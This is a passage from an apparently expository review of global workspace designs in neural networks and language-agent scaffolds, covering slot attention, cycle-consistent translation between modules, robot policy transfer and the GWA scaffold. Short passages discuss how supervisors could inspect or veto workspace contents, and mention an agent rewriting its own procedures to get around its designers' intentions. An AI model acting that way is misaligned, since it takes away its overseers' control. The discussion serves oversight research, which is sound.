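Slot 1 now mostly describes the car ahead, and slot 2 mostly describes the screech. Without the top-two rule, the other three modules would have supplied about 19% of the update to slot 1.

Suppose that during the broadcast, the steering module's query scores 1 against slot 1 and 0 against slot 2. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the module adds the weighted mixture of the two slots to its own state. Although it wrote to neither slot, the steering module has received information from two other modules in one step. A message from a single module could not provide this combination.

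### When shared slots are cheaper

Full pairwise attention scores each of the *n* modules against every module, including itself, which takes *n*² scores. A workspace takes *n* × *m* scores for writing and the same number for reading, or 2*nm* in total. The car example therefore needs 25 scores with pairwise attention and 20 with the workspace.

| Modules | Pairwise attention | Workspace with 2 slots | Workspace with 8 slots |
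|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 20 | 80 |
| 10 | 100 | 40 | 160 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |

The workspace needs less computation only if there are more than twice as many modules as slots. Beyond that point the saving grows quickly, because the computation it needs rises in proportion to *n* as long as the number of slots stays fixed. Goyal and colleagues found that they could keep the number of slots nearly fixed.

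A model that generates text one word at a time must not use information from later words, so Goyal and colleagues suggest keeping a separate version of the workspace for each position. If each version had to score all the earlier positions from scratch, the amount of computation would again grow with the square of the text's length.

### Results on images, video and games

The simplest test was to decide whether three clusters of dots form an equilateral triangle. The image had 256 patches and the workspace had eight slots, so the workspace needed 4,096 attention scores, compared with 65,536 for pairwise attention. The workspace model learned faster than an ordinary four-layer transformer and became more accurate. Most of the patches are blank, so limiting writing to the workspace would plausibly help.

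An outside group could not confirm this advantage. Sun, Ochiai and colleagues (2023), in *Associative Transformer*, rebuilt the workspace network using the recommended settings. It reached 92% accuracy on the triangles, while a plain vision transformer reached more than 99%. The plain network had almost seven times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but when Sun and colleagues enlarged the workspace network to slightly more than that size, its accuracy fell to 82%.

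The workspace did better on Sort-of-CLEVR, a set of questions about pictures of six coloured shapes. Some questions are about one shape, and others are about relations, such as which shape is closest to the red one. Goyal and colleagues found that their network learned faster than ordinary transformers and answered both kinds of question more accurately. When Sun and colleagues tested it, the network got 73% of the relational questions right, compared with 63% for a far larger plain transformer. It did slightly worse on questions about a single shape, with 96% against nearly 100%. This is the best evidence for the design, because an independent group found the gain on questions that require a network to combine information.

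Goyal and colleagues also used this task to test what caused the gain. When they replaced the workspace with two rounds of pairwise attention per layer, performance dropped significantly, so extra rounds of communication do not explain the gain. When they cleared the slots at every layer, the network learned much more slowly.

In CATER, a video task, the network must find which of 36 squares contains a target object at the end, even if another object has covered it. The ordinary transformer was right 70.8% of the time and the best workspace version 71.3%. The error ranges overlap, though Goyal and colleagues treat the result as support for their hypothesis. The task was also a poor test of a bottleneck, because the transformer received only ten positions and the workspace had eight slots. At that size, the workspace computes more attention scores than pairwise attention.

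Three more experiments started from networks that were already modular, and replaced only the way the modules communicate:

- For images of four handwritten digits in a row, the network predicted one pixel at a time. The error was 0.000058 for a plain transformer, 0.000050 for a modular one and 0.000042 for a modular one with two shared slots. All three had between 1 and 1.8 million parameters.
- For Atari games, the team trained recurrent independent mechanisms on one game and then on another, with and without a workspace, over 36 pairs of games. The workspace raised performance by a median of 13% on the first game and 11% on the second. This was the only one of these tests in which the network had to act, and it suggests that learning the second game did less damage to the first.
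- For language, the team used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 103 million words and punctuation marks. The workspace consistently improved a modular transformer that had done poorly. The reported comparison has no ordinary transformer, so it does not show whether the workspace made up the lost ground. Words also still exchanged information by ordinary attention, and the two slots connected only four modules inside certain layers.

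### Changing the slots and the competition

Goyal and colleagues varied the number of slots in a task where the network is shown bouncing balls and predicts their next positions. The baseline was SCOFF, one of their earlier networks, whose modules communicate in pairs. The first score measures how well the network assigns different balls to different modules, and a perfect score is 1.

| Slots | Separation of the balls | Prediction error |
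|---|---|---|
| None (pairwise) | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.351 | 0.080 |

The gain with five slots is by far the largest in the paper. The drop at ten supports the claim that a capacity limit is useful in itself, since a bigger workspace should otherwise do at least as well. But two slots were worse than no workspace. The designer therefore has to find a number of slots that suits the task, which is a problem for a general agent because the number of relevant objects around it may change from three to thirty within a day.

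The results on strict competition are mixed. On the video task, letting only the top five positions write gave slightly lower accuracy than letting all of them write with different weights, but it placed the correct square among the network's five best guesses slightly more often. On WikiText-103, the strict version performed best.

Sun and colleagues offer stronger evidence for limiting how many inputs can write to memory. Their variant of the design averaged 79.7% over three image tasks. Without this limit, the average fell to 73.8%, below the 77.4% of the same network with no workspace layer. Their memory is an unusual workspace, though, because it stops changing once training ends. At test time it holds general patterns from the training images and can't take in anything about the current image.

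The theory behind these designs also predicts that competition will make modules specialise. This happened with the digit images, where one module of the workspace network was active on the digits and two on different parts of the background. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) tested specialisation more carefully, using artificial data in which the rule that produced each example was known. Networks whose modules were assigned to rules by hand did best, particularly when there were many rules. Networks that had to learn the assignment did only slightly better than a single undivided network, and some of their modules never became active. None of these networks had a shared workspace, but the result is a reason not to assume that competition alone produces useful specialists.

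### Whether the gain comes from a workspace

A sceptic could say that the slots help only because they make attention sparse, so that the network ignores most of its input. Theories of consciousness would then have little to do with the benefit. *GAttANet* (2021) gives this view some support. It adds a very similar mechanism to an image-recognition network and treats the mechanism as independent of global workspace theory, though as a possible building block for a larger workspace.

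The experiments include two baselines that help separate these explanations. One is a sparse transformer, which limits attention to a fixed pattern and has no workspace. The other is the Set Transformer, which passes information through a small bottleneck whose queries stay fixed after training. On the video task they scored 70.6% and 65.3% respectively, so neither sparsity nor a bottleneck improved on the ordinary transformer's 70.8%. Goyal and colleagues also report that their model clearly outperformed the Set Transformer on the triangles task. These comparisons suggest that a bottleneck works better when its current content can affect what enters next. Global workspace theory includes this feature, but so do ordinary networks with memory, and an engineer could have arrived at it without knowing the theory.

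### From small tasks to large models

Success on tasks like these does not guarantee success in a large model. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten network designs and found that the best one can change as the networks grow. Results from Sun and colleagues suggest that shared slots have a similar problem. Their smallest workspace network, with 2.2 million parameters, averaged 70.3% over three image tasks. The version with 16.6 million parameters averaged 68.7%, while plain transformers improved with size. The larger version did gain on one of the three tasks, and all these networks are tiny by current standards. The results show that the advantage can disappear well before a network reaches billions of parameters, but not what would happen at that size.

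Meanwhile, language models reached their present abilities using ordinary transformers, in which each token (a word or piece of a word) can attend to every earlier one. This takes a lot of computation on long texts, so some developers have recently restricted attention. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a large language model with a small added component, called an indexer, that scores all the earlier tokens. The main attention then uses only the tokens with the highest scores. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports that the GLM-5 family of models uses the same method.

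*ADIndex* (2026) calculates that if each token attends to at most *K* others in a text of length *L*, the computation for the main attention grows with *L* × *K* instead of *L*². With *ADIndex*'s setting of *K* = 2,048 and a text of 100,000 tokens, the main attention computes about 200 million scores, where full attention over earlier tokens would need about 5 billion. But the indexer still has to score every earlier token for each new one. Each score takes little compute, yet *Multi-layer Indexer* finds that the indexer takes up most of the time on long texts.

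These models select by competition, as a workspace does, but they have no shared content because each token selects its own set of earlier tokens. In the car example, the steering module might read about the car ahead while the lane module read about a junction, and nothing would combine the two. A newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, is somewhat closer to a workspace. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), about half of its long-range attention layers read a memory that compresses the text by a factor of 128. All later tokens can read this memory, but it grows with the text, so it has no fixed capacity.

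*Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) gives pretrained language models a different component, which rewrites parts of their stored memory after each reasoning step. The model can still use the rest of the memory, so despite its name, the design does not force information through a few slots. The large models show that developers find selection worthwhile when attention requires a lot of compute, but those models provide no evidence for sharing, the part of the design that comes from global workspace theory.

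### What people can read in the slots

Bengio hoped that small conscious states would make networks easier to explain, because a state with only a few concepts should be easy to turn into a sentence. The slots that Goyal and colleagues built are not easy to turn into sentences, because each is a list of numbers trained to help with the task, and nothing requires those numbers to correspond to words. The maps of active modules in the digit experiment show which module worked on which pixels, but not what the modules wrote.

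*Concept-Centric Transformers* (2023) tries to fill this gap by combining the shared workspace with modules that learn concepts from the objects in an image. The aim is a network that people can interpret without a separate tool to explain it.

Correcting a decision is harder still. An engineer who disagreed with LIDA's refusal of a posting could find the responsible entry and rewrite it. In a trained network, the same behaviour depends on the six matrices, the gates and the modules' own parameters. Goyal and colleagues did not try to change a decision by editing a slot, silence the slots of a trained network, or transplant content between inputs. Where the slots are the only route between modules, any information one module gets from another must pass through them. In the language experiment, however, ordinary attention gave words a second route, and *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026)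 reports that a trained model can bypass its built-in broadcast when the design allows it.

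## A workspace that joins separately trained vision, language and action

Goyal and colleagues trained all the modules of their slot-based workspace together, which doesn't help an engineer who wants to join existing networks, such as an image recogniser, a language model and a robot's controller. Each of these represents the world in its own way, so none can use another's output directly. *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* (VanRullen and Kanai, 2020) proposed a workspace that translates between them. Rufin VanRullen's group in Toulouse has since tested the idea piece by piece on small tasks, and Ryota Kanai and colleagues at Araya, a Tokyo company, have built a workspace agent that navigates by sight and sound. The translation works well enough that a simulated robot can learn a task from a list of coordinates and then do it from camera images with no further training. There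 is much less evidence that the workspace has to be narrow.

### Translating between latent spaces

A trained network converts each input into a latent representation, a list of numbers that encodes the features relevant to its task. An image network gives similar lists to two photographs of cats, and a language network gives similar lists to the words "cat" and "dog". But because the two networks were trained separately, the third number in one network's list is unrelated to the third number in the other's.

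VanRullen and Kanai put a shared space, the global latent workspace, between the modules. Each module keeps its own latent space and gets two translators. An encoder turns the module's representation into the workspace's code, and a decoder turns the workspace's code into the module's own. VanRullen and Kanai use a tiger to show how the whole system would run:

1. The current task has already connected some modules to the workspace and left others disconnected.
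2. The vision module recognises a tiger. Attention compares a query from the workspace with a key from each module, and a module whose key matches gets in. An exceptionally strong or surprising input has a "master key", which gets it in whatever the query.
3. The workspace copies the vision module's representation, and the decoders translate it for every other module. The word "tiger" and a plan to run away now both exist inside the workspace.
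4. Only connected modules use their translations. The agent runs if its motor module is connected, and says "tiger" if its speech module is.

The proposal therefore separates having a plan from carrying it out, which could help anyone supervising the agent. VanRullen and Kanai recommended making the workspace about as wide as each module's latent space, or somewhat wider, but much narrower than all of them combined, so that inputs have to compete for entry. They predicted that such a system would cope better with unfamiliar inputs and could combine its modules to do new tasks. They left open how attention should learn which inputs to let in.

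### The cycle-consistency objective

Engineers could train the translators on matched pairs, such as pictures with captions, but many combinations of modules have few such pairs or none. VanRullen and Kanai give the example that no particular smell goes with a given state of a video game. They therefore borrowed cycle consistency from machine translation. If a system translates a French sentence into Japanese and back, it should return the original, and a programmer can check this without a correct Japanese version.

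Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen (2023), in *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace*, built a first version with two modules, vision and language. Let *x* be the vision module's representation of an image and *y* the language module's representation of its description. The encoders are *e*ᵥ and *e*ₜ, for vision and text, and the decoders are *d*ᵥ and *d*ₜ. Training tries to reduce four losses:

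- Translation: ½ [ ‖*d*ₜ(*e*ᵥ(*x*)) − *y*‖² + ‖*d*ᵥ(*e*ₜ(*y*)) − *x*‖² ]. The image should translate into its description, and the description into its image.
- Contrastive: −Σᵢ log *s*ᵢᵢ − Σᵢ≠ⱼ log(1 − *s*ᵢⱼ). The score *s*ᵢⱼ is close to 1 when image *i* and description *j* have similar codes in the workspace. The loss pulls matching codes together and pushes the rest apart.
- Demi-cycle: ½ [ ‖*d*ᵥ(*e*ᵥ(*x*)) − *x*‖² + ‖*d*ₜ(*e*ₜ(*y*)) − *y*‖² ]. A representation that enters the workspace and returns to the same module should come back unchanged.
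- Full cycle: ½ [ ‖*d*ᵥ(*e*ₜ(*d*ₜ(*e*ᵥ(*x*)))) − *x*‖² + ‖*d*ₜ(*e*ᵥ(*d*ᵥ(*e*ₜ(*y*)))) − *y*‖² ]. A representation that goes to the other module and back should also come back unchanged.

The total loss is a weighted sum of the four losses. The translation and contrastive losses need matched pairs of pictures and captions, but the cycle losses can use unmatched pictures and captions.

Suppose the vision module describes a triangle with three numbers: horizontal position 0.8, vertical position 0.6 and size −0.5. (The numbers are invented, and the real module uses twelve.) The vision encoder puts this description into the workspace, and the language decoder turns it into the representation of "a small triangle at the top right". The language encoder then puts that representation back into the workspace, and the vision decoder returns 0.8, 0.2 and −0.5, which places the triangle too low. The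 squared difference is (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.16. Training adjusts both encoders and both decoders to reduce this difference, and it doesn't need a human-written caption to do so.

A perfect round trip doesn't guarantee a correct translation. If the system turned "top" into "bottom" on the way out and reversed the mistake on the way back, the cycle loss would be zero. Devillers and colleagues give the example of matching a, b and c with 1, 2 and 3. Any one-to-one pairing gives a perfect round trip, but supplying two of the pairs determines the third. Some matched data is therefore necessary, though possibly not much.

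The method also assumes that both modules describe the same things in similar detail. "Light green" covers many shades, so the method cannot recover a shape's exact colour from an English sentence. Devillers and colleagues wonder whether the method would work for matching Impressionist paintings to Baudelaire's poems.

### How much matched data the cycles save

Devillers and colleagues made two sets of artificial images. *Simple Shapes* has 500,000 small pictures of a single egg, triangle or diamond, which varies in size, position, rotation and colour. *Factory* has 200,000 pictures of a simulated shop floor on which only a table changes. Each picture comes with a list of exact attributes and an English sentence generated from it. They then hid most of the matches between pictures and descriptions, and measured how many a network needed to translate well between the two.

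The networks in the main comparison had the same architecture and differed only in their losses, so the baseline is better matched than in most tests of workspaces. The table gives the reduction in matched pairs when training included cycle losses.

| Images | Described by | Matched pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Shapes | Attribute list | About 6 times fewer (5,000 instead of 30,000) |
| Simple Shapes | English sentence | 4.5 times fewer |
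| Factory | Attribute list | About 7 times fewer |
| Factory | English sentence | 4.3 times fewer |

Cycle consistency, not the workspace, produced the large saving in paired examples. Devillers and colleagues count a network as having a workspace only if its training both aligns the two modules' codes and teaches the decoders to translate back out of the shared space. A network trained with translation and full-cycle losses but no alignment has no shared space, yet it also needed fewer pairs.

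The workspace helped when a skill learned on pictures had to be applied to sentences. In an odd-one-out test, a classifier learned to pick the picture that had nothing in common with two others. The researchers then tested it on three sentences, or on two sentences and a picture. Only the networks with a workspace transferred the skill well. The others lost a good deal of accuracy, though they still did better than the one-in-three rate expected from guessing.

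Training the decoders also improved accuracy on tasks that didn't use them. Devillers and colleagues trained one network with only the contrastive loss, the method behind OpenAI's image-and-caption model CLIP, and another with all four losses. They tested both on naming shapes by matching each picture to typical sentences. The contrastive-only network was right 87.2% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the network with all four losses. The gap was smaller on photographs. After both networks were trained on COCO, a set of everyday scenes with human-written captions, a simple classifier sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories with 50.3% accuracy using the contrastive-only network and 55.7% using the other.

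The team ran each of the main experiments only once, so chance could account for some of the smaller differences. The language module started from BERT, a pretrained language model, but the team added a network that compressed BERT's 768 numbers to 12 and trained it partly to predict the shapes' attributes. The attributes may be harder to align with an unmodified language model. The project's summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of funded research, gives the saving as 5 to 10 times, higher than the 4 to 7 times in the published work.

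### A policy that survives a change of senses

A policy is the part of an agent that chooses actions. If two senses share a code, a policy trained on one sense should also work with the other. *Zero-shot cross-modal transfer of Reinforcement Learning policies through a Global Workspace* (Maytié, Devillers and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two simulated environments.

In one, a robot has to reach a table on a factory floor. It can roll up to 5 centimetres or turn up to about 11 degrees at each step. The robot receives either a camera image or a list with the exact position, angle and colour of the table and its own position and angle. At every step its reward is

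reward = −distance to the table − 10 × angle away from the table,

and a collision costs it 10,000 points. The other environment uses Simple Shapes, and the agent has to move a shape to the centre of the picture and turn it to point upwards. The team trained the workspace first, froze it, and then trained a policy by trial and error on one kind of input. Finally they switched the input without any retraining.

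With the full workspace, policies did almost as well after the switch as before it, in both directions and both environments, even when the workspace had learned from only a quarter of the matched pairs in Factory and a hundredth in Simple Shapes. Neither a workspace without cycle losses nor the CLIP-style version transferred well in either environment, whether trained on all the matched pairs or only a fraction. AVAE, an earlier system designed for the same kind of transfer, transferred well only in Simple Shapes with all the matched pairs. Each result averages five training runs of the policy, which makes these results more reliable than those on data savings.

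In the factory, the table is often out of the camera's view, so a policy trained directly on the vision module's output did worse than one trained on the exact list of positions and angles. Passing the images through the workspace first closed most of this gap, apparently because learning to translate images into positions and angles had made the useful information easier to find.

This is the clearest gain in capability that the Toulouse group has reported, and it could help a robot whose camera fails. However, the policy never uses the broadcast. After training, one encoder writes to the workspace, the policy reads it, and the decoders are unused. The senses don't compete for entry, because only one is active at a time. Broadcast improved the code during training by forcing the encoders to keep enough detail for the decoders to rebuild each input. An agent with several modules that react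 to one another's broadcasts would be a much fuller test of Baars's theory.

*Multimodal Dreaming* (2025) takes a step in that direction by adding a world model, a network that learns to predict how the environment will respond to an action. The world model and the policy both work on the workspace's code. VanRullen and Kanai had singled out world models as especially useful because an agent could query one repeatedly to plan ahead.

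### Adding numbers one step at a time

Planning requires an agent to use the result of one operation as the input to the next. *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace* (Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen, 2025) studies this with single-digit addition. The system has an input module that reads a digit, an increment module that adds one, and an output module that gives the answer. A small recurrent network, the router, selects which module to use at each of 20 time steps.

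To compute 3 + 2, the system should load the 2 into the workspace, send it through the increment module three times, and pass the resulting 5 to the output. (Totals above 9 wrap around, so 9 + 2 gives 1.) The content of the workspace at time *t* is

*w*(*t*) = *g*ᵢ(*t*) × input + *g*ₐ(*t*) × incremented content + *g*ₒ(*t*) × output,

where the three gates *g* are weights from the router that add up to 1, and the incremented content comes from the workspace at the previous step. Nobody told the router the right sequence in the final stage of training. It worked the sequence out from errors in the answer.

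In the simplest version, the researchers wrote the increment module by hand, and the system answered every test problem correctly. In a harder version, the system had to read handwritten digits and learn to increment them, and its accuracy was 90.0%. In this version, the router often kept incrementing after it had given the answer.

The researchers used the simple version to compare the workspace system with other networks. They left some values of the first number out of training and then tested on them, so a network that had only ever added 1 to 7 might have to add 9. Despite having fewer parameters, the workspace system did significantly better than an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, and better than a transformer, in every condition except training on 1 to 7 and testing on 8. The networks' internal states explain the difference. The workspace system took longer to answer when it had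 more to add, as a child counting on fingers would, while the LSTM and the transformer settled on an answer at once and had evidently memorised the sums.

The baselines were not well matched, though. The workspace system started with a perfect, handwritten module for adding one, while the LSTM and transformer had to learn addition. A fair baseline would be an LSTM that could call the same module and store the result in an ordinary variable, and it might generalise just as well. The experiment does show that a router can learn, from final answers alone, how to chain existing skills, which is useful whether or not the system counts as a workspace.

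### Attention that discounts a corrupted input

Devillers and colleagues had left out competition because they had only two modules and let one write at a time. Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, let several modules write at once and added attention to weigh them. If *g*ᵢ is the code that module *i* offers, the system first mixes all the codes equally into a draft, *z*₀. It then calculates

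*α*ᵢ = softmax(*K* *g*ᵢ · *Q* *z*₀) and *z* = tanh(Σ *α*ᵢ *g*ᵢ).

*K* and *Q* are learned matrices that produce the keys and the query, *α*ᵢ is the weight of module *i*, and *z* is the final content of the workspace.

In Simple Shapes, the team added noise to two of the three inputs, chosen at random for each example, and had the system classify the shape's attributes. They had already trained the workspace and the classifiers on clean data and frozen them, so they trained only the attention mechanism's 4,544 parameters on noisy examples. They compared the system with two baselines, GMU, which weighs individual features, and DynMM, which picks among several ways of combining inputs. All of GMU's 113,340 parameters and DynMM's 92,578 were trained on the noisy task, but the workspace was still more robust to noise than either.

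Attention trained on one classification task also helped on others without retraining. The team then trained attention on two inputs and added a third that it had never weighed before. The attention mechanism gave the new input less weight when it was noisy. GMU and DynMM could not be tested this way because they only accept a fixed number of inputs. A robot needs this kind of flexibility when it gains a sensor or starts a new job with a damaged one.

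The team repeated the corruption test on a task where the system had to name a film's genres from its poster and synopsis. Even the heaviest corruption lowered performance by only 7 percent, so there was less for attention to recover. Attention also helped on uncorrupted data, presumably because the poster is sometimes a better guide to genre than the synopsis. On that data, the system performed comparably to leading systems and took much less computation to train, but Bertin-Johannet and colleagues do not treat this as a strict ranking because the systems differed in several other ways.

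In these experiments the noise was in the modules' outputs, where attention could filter it. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) instead added noise to the workspace slots of small agents, and found that an agent whose policy read the slots directly was extremely sensitive to it. A shared workspace protects an agent from one bad sensor, but a fault in the workspace itself affects everything that depends on it.

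### What a supervisor could see

The decoders make these systems easier to interpret than the slots of Goyal and colleagues, which are hard to put into words. Anything in a latent workspace can be translated into every module's format, so people can choose the one they find easiest to read. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen used the vision decoder to display the workspace as handwritten digits while their system added 9 to 0. The display counts from 0 to 9, then shows nonsense once the system has answered. Attention weights are just as easy to read. If a film classifier makes a strange choice, people can check its weights to see whether it relied on the poster or the synopsis.

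Even in a system this small, the workspace contains only part of the explanation for what the system does. In the addition task, the router receives the first number directly and tracks how many increments remain, but never writes that count to the workspace. A supervisor watching the digits would see 4, 5, 6 without being able to tell when the system would stop. Maytié's robot has no such side channel, because its policy receives information about the world only through the workspace. The policy therefore has to rely on the workspace, but the process that leads it to turn left is still hidden in its parameters.

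Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen overrode the router with the right sequence of gates while training the increment module, so people can evidently control the system by hand. The Toulouse experiments don't test whether editing a finished agent's workspace would change its behaviour as intended, or whether the change would last after more training. The step that VanRullen and Kanai placed between forming a motor plan and connecting the motor module would be an obvious place for a human veto, but none of these systems includes it yet.

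### Whether the channel needs to be narrow

Most of the results above require only a shared code, not a limited channel. The main networks that Devillers and colleagues compared had equally wide workspaces, so the comparison can't show the effect of width. For Simple Shapes, the workspace held 12 numbers, as many as the vision module produced, and a complete list of a shape's attributes has only 11, so a full description could fit. Bertin-Johannet and colleagues used a workspace of 32 numbers for inputs of 8, 10 and 64. That is narrower than the combined inputs, which total 82 numbers, as VanRullen and Kanai intended, but wider than two of the three individual inputs.

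The addition task comes closest to showing a benefit from limited capacity. The workspace can usefully hold only one running total, and the increment module receives nothing else, which all but forces the system to work step by step. Working this way let it handle numbers it had not been trained on. This is a reasonable argument for limited capacity, but Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen didn't test a wider workspace.

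In *Design and evaluation of a global workspace agent*, Dossa, Arulkumaran, Kanai and colleagues (2024) designed an agent to meet the conditions for a global workspace that Butlin and colleagues had proposed. They trained it by imitation to navigate realistic 3D environments using sight and sound, and they varied the size of its working memory. When working memory was small, the agent performed better and more robustly than a standard recurrent network.

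That result is evidence that a workspace helps an agent use scarce memory well, but not that scarcity itself is good for the agent. If the advantage is confined to small sizes, an engineer with memory to spare could enlarge the recurrent network instead. The case for a limit would be stronger if the workspace agent got worse as its memory grew, as the bouncing-ball network of Goyal and colleagues did when it went from five slots to ten. Still, Dossa and colleagues ran one of the more demanding tests of a trained workspace, because their agent had to act in a fairly realistic setting with two senses at once.

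### Small workspaces and large multimodal models

While the Toulouse group worked with shapes and tables, other developers trained general multimodal models end to end on much larger collections of captioned images. Devillers and colleagues report that CLIP learned from 400 million pairs and Google's CoCa from more than 4 billion. Simple Shapes has 500,000 in total, so CLIP had 800 times as many and CoCa more than 8,000 times as many. Those two models date from 2021 and 2022, and the gap is probably wider for current models. The networks in Maytié's factory were also small, with about 1.3 million parameters in each encoder or decoder. Models trained end to end can already describe pictures and draw from descriptions without a global workspace.

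Devillers and Maytié's workspace outperformed a network of their own that used CLIP's training method on the same small datasets. That is a narrower result than CORDIS suggests when it describes the workspace as improving on "state-of-the-art multimodal AI systems like CLIP". Devillers and Maytié showed that adding decoders and cycles improves on the contrastive method when data is limited. With hundreds of millions of captions, the contrastive method might do just as well without them.

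The group replies that the large models need too much data. People learn to connect sight and language from far fewer matched examples, and Devillers and colleagues call the current approach "brute-force". Maytié and colleagues add that matched data is hard to collect for robots. No internet-sized archive pairs camera images with joint angles, so a method that needs a fifth of the pairs could make some projects possible that otherwise wouldn't be. Bertin-Johannet and colleagues note that engineers who lack the resources for a huge model usually fall back on small fusion networks, which they must retrain whenever the task or the sensors change. A frozen workspace with a few thousand adjustable parameters avoids both problems. Since the modules can be any pretrained networks, the workspace could stay small while the modules grow.

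This is a good argument for robotics, where matched data is scarce and the policy-transfer results apply directly. It is less persuasive for general intelligence. Devillers and colleagues found smaller savings with English sentences, the more realistic case, than with tidy attribute lists, although they hope that the richness of real data would make alignment more precise. The demands on attention would also grow with every module that competed for entry. The Toulouse systems described here join at most three modules, and one of the three in the film system is a list of genres.

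## Workspaces built around language models

The Toulouse group needed encoders, decoders and cycle losses because separately trained networks don't represent information in the same way. Engineers can avoid these components by using language models, since modules that all read and write text can exchange plain sentences. A language agent is a language model that runs in a loop with memory, goals and tools. A program called a scaffold calls the model repeatedly, stores its memory and passes on its outputs. Some recent scaffolds are explicitly based on global workspace theory. The best tested of them, MIRROR, made seven language models much better at remembering a user's safety needs. However, most of the gain came from a short running summary, which an engineer could have added without the theory.

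### CoALA's vocabulary for language agents

A language model keeps no information between calls, so the scaffold has to supply whatever the model needs each time. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposed a framework called CoALA for what a scaffold should store and how it should choose actions. Much of the framework comes from Soar and other cognitive architectures.

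Sumers and colleagues turned to cognitive architectures such as Soar because language models resemble production rules. Production rules began as rules for rewriting text, such as *XYZ* → *XWZ*, which replaces *Y* with *W*. A language model rewrites a prompt *X* by adding a continuation *Y*, or *X* → *X Y*, and it assigns a probability *P*(*Y* | *X*) to each possible continuation. It is therefore a kind of production system with learned, probabilistic rules. Programmers had to write many of Soar's rules by hand. They don't have to write a language model's rules, but they can't read them from its billions of parameters the way they could read Soar's. Sumers and colleagues suggest that the controls developed for production systems could also organise language models.

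They illustrate the framework with an imaginary shopping assistant, which needs four kinds of memory:

- Working memory holds the current conversation, the agent's goals and the results of its latest steps.
- Episodic memory holds records of past events, here the customer's earlier purchases and conversations.
- Semantic memory holds facts, here the items for sale.
- Procedural memory holds skills, partly in the model's parameters and partly in the scaffold's code.

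Suppose a customer wants boots like the last pair, but waterproof. The assistant retrieves the earlier purchase into working memory and proposes searches. It evaluates whether the results would satisfy the customer, selects the best set and shows it. Afterwards it can store a summary of the conversation in episodic memory.

Many agents skip parts of this cycle. SayCan, a kitchen robot, scores a fixed list of 551 skills instead of proposing actions. ReAct, a widely used design, reasons once and then acts without comparing alternatives. Tree of Thoughts proposes, evaluates and selects among partial solutions to a puzzle, but has no long-term memory. Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, writes its own skills as code and saves the ones that work.

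Working memory in CoALA is much closer to Soar's working memory than to a global workspace, although Sumers and colleagues call it the "central hub" of a language agent. Its contents don't have to compete for a place in it, and the agent doesn't broadcast them. The scaffold builds each prompt from whichever part of working memory its programmer thought relevant. CoALA is a way of describing agents and makes no prediction that a benchmark could test, but *MAPLE* (2026), a design for agents that adapt to individual users, still uses its four types of memory as a reference point.

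The framework also gives designers a simple way to limit what an agent can change, by making some of its memories read-only. The shopping assistant can write to its record of customers, but can only read the catalogue and its own code. Sumers and colleagues consider changing procedural memory much riskier than changing the other memories, because an agent that rewrites its own procedures could introduce bugs or get around its designers' intentions.

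### One tick of Global Workspace Agents

Two copies of a language model that answer each other soon start to agree and repeat themselves, according to *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (Shang, April 2026), which cites earlier research on debates between models. As a remedy, the paper proposes Global Workspace Agents (GWA), a scaffold in which five agents with different instructions share a workspace. GWA runs in cycles called cognitive ticks, each with four phases.

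1. *Perceive and retrieve.* The Attention agent reads the short-term memory and any new message, then names one to three things worth recalling. The scaffold searches long-term memory for them. The shared state at tick *t* is

   *S*ₜ = STMₜ ∪ INPUTₜ ∪ RAGₜ ∪ *P*,

   which joins the short-term memory, the message, the retrieved memories and a fixed description of the agent's character and aims.
2. *Think.* The Generator agent writes several candidate thoughts from different angles. The Critic agent gives each one a score from −5 to +5 and a sentence or two of criticism.
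3. *Arbitrate.* The Meta agent reads the candidates and criticisms and picks a winner. It doesn't have to pick the one with the highest score. It also decides whether the winner is ready to become a reply.
4. *Update and articulate.* The winning thought enters short-term memory. If it is ready, the Response agent turns it into a reply. Otherwise the message stays in the shared state, with a reminder that someone is waiting, and another tick begins.

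Suppose a gardener asks why her tomato leaves are turning yellow. The Generator might suggest too much water, too little nitrogen and the normal ageing of the lower leaves. The Critic might score these 3, 2 and 1, and add that the answer depends on which leaves are yellow. The Meta agent could then choose the third thought despite its low score and request another tick, which would start with that thought in memory.

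GWA departs from Baars's theory in several ways. In Baars's account, specialists compete to put their own results in the workspace. In GWA, the Generator produces all the competing thoughts and the Meta agent chooses among them, much like the central executive Baars wanted to do without. Shang describes agents that become active when a broadcast is relevant to them, but the published algorithm calls them in a fixed order. The algorithm also has a step that awaits an outside trigger, at the start and after each reply. If the program really waits at that step, GWA can keep thinking about a message indefinitely but can't start thinking without one, although Shang aimed for continuous, self-directed thought.

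### The entropy signal and the two memories

To stop the agents from repeating themselves, GWA measures how varied their thoughts are and makes the Generator more adventurous when variety is low. An embedding model first turns the winning thought into a list of numbers, *h*, such that thoughts with similar meanings have similar lists. GWA compares *h* with the centres of *K* clusters of thoughts:

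*d*ₖ = 1 − cos(*h*, *C*ₖ)

*p*ₖ = exp(−*d*ₖ/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(−*d*ⱼ/*τ*)

*H* = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

*T* = *T*₀ + *α* exp(−*βH*)

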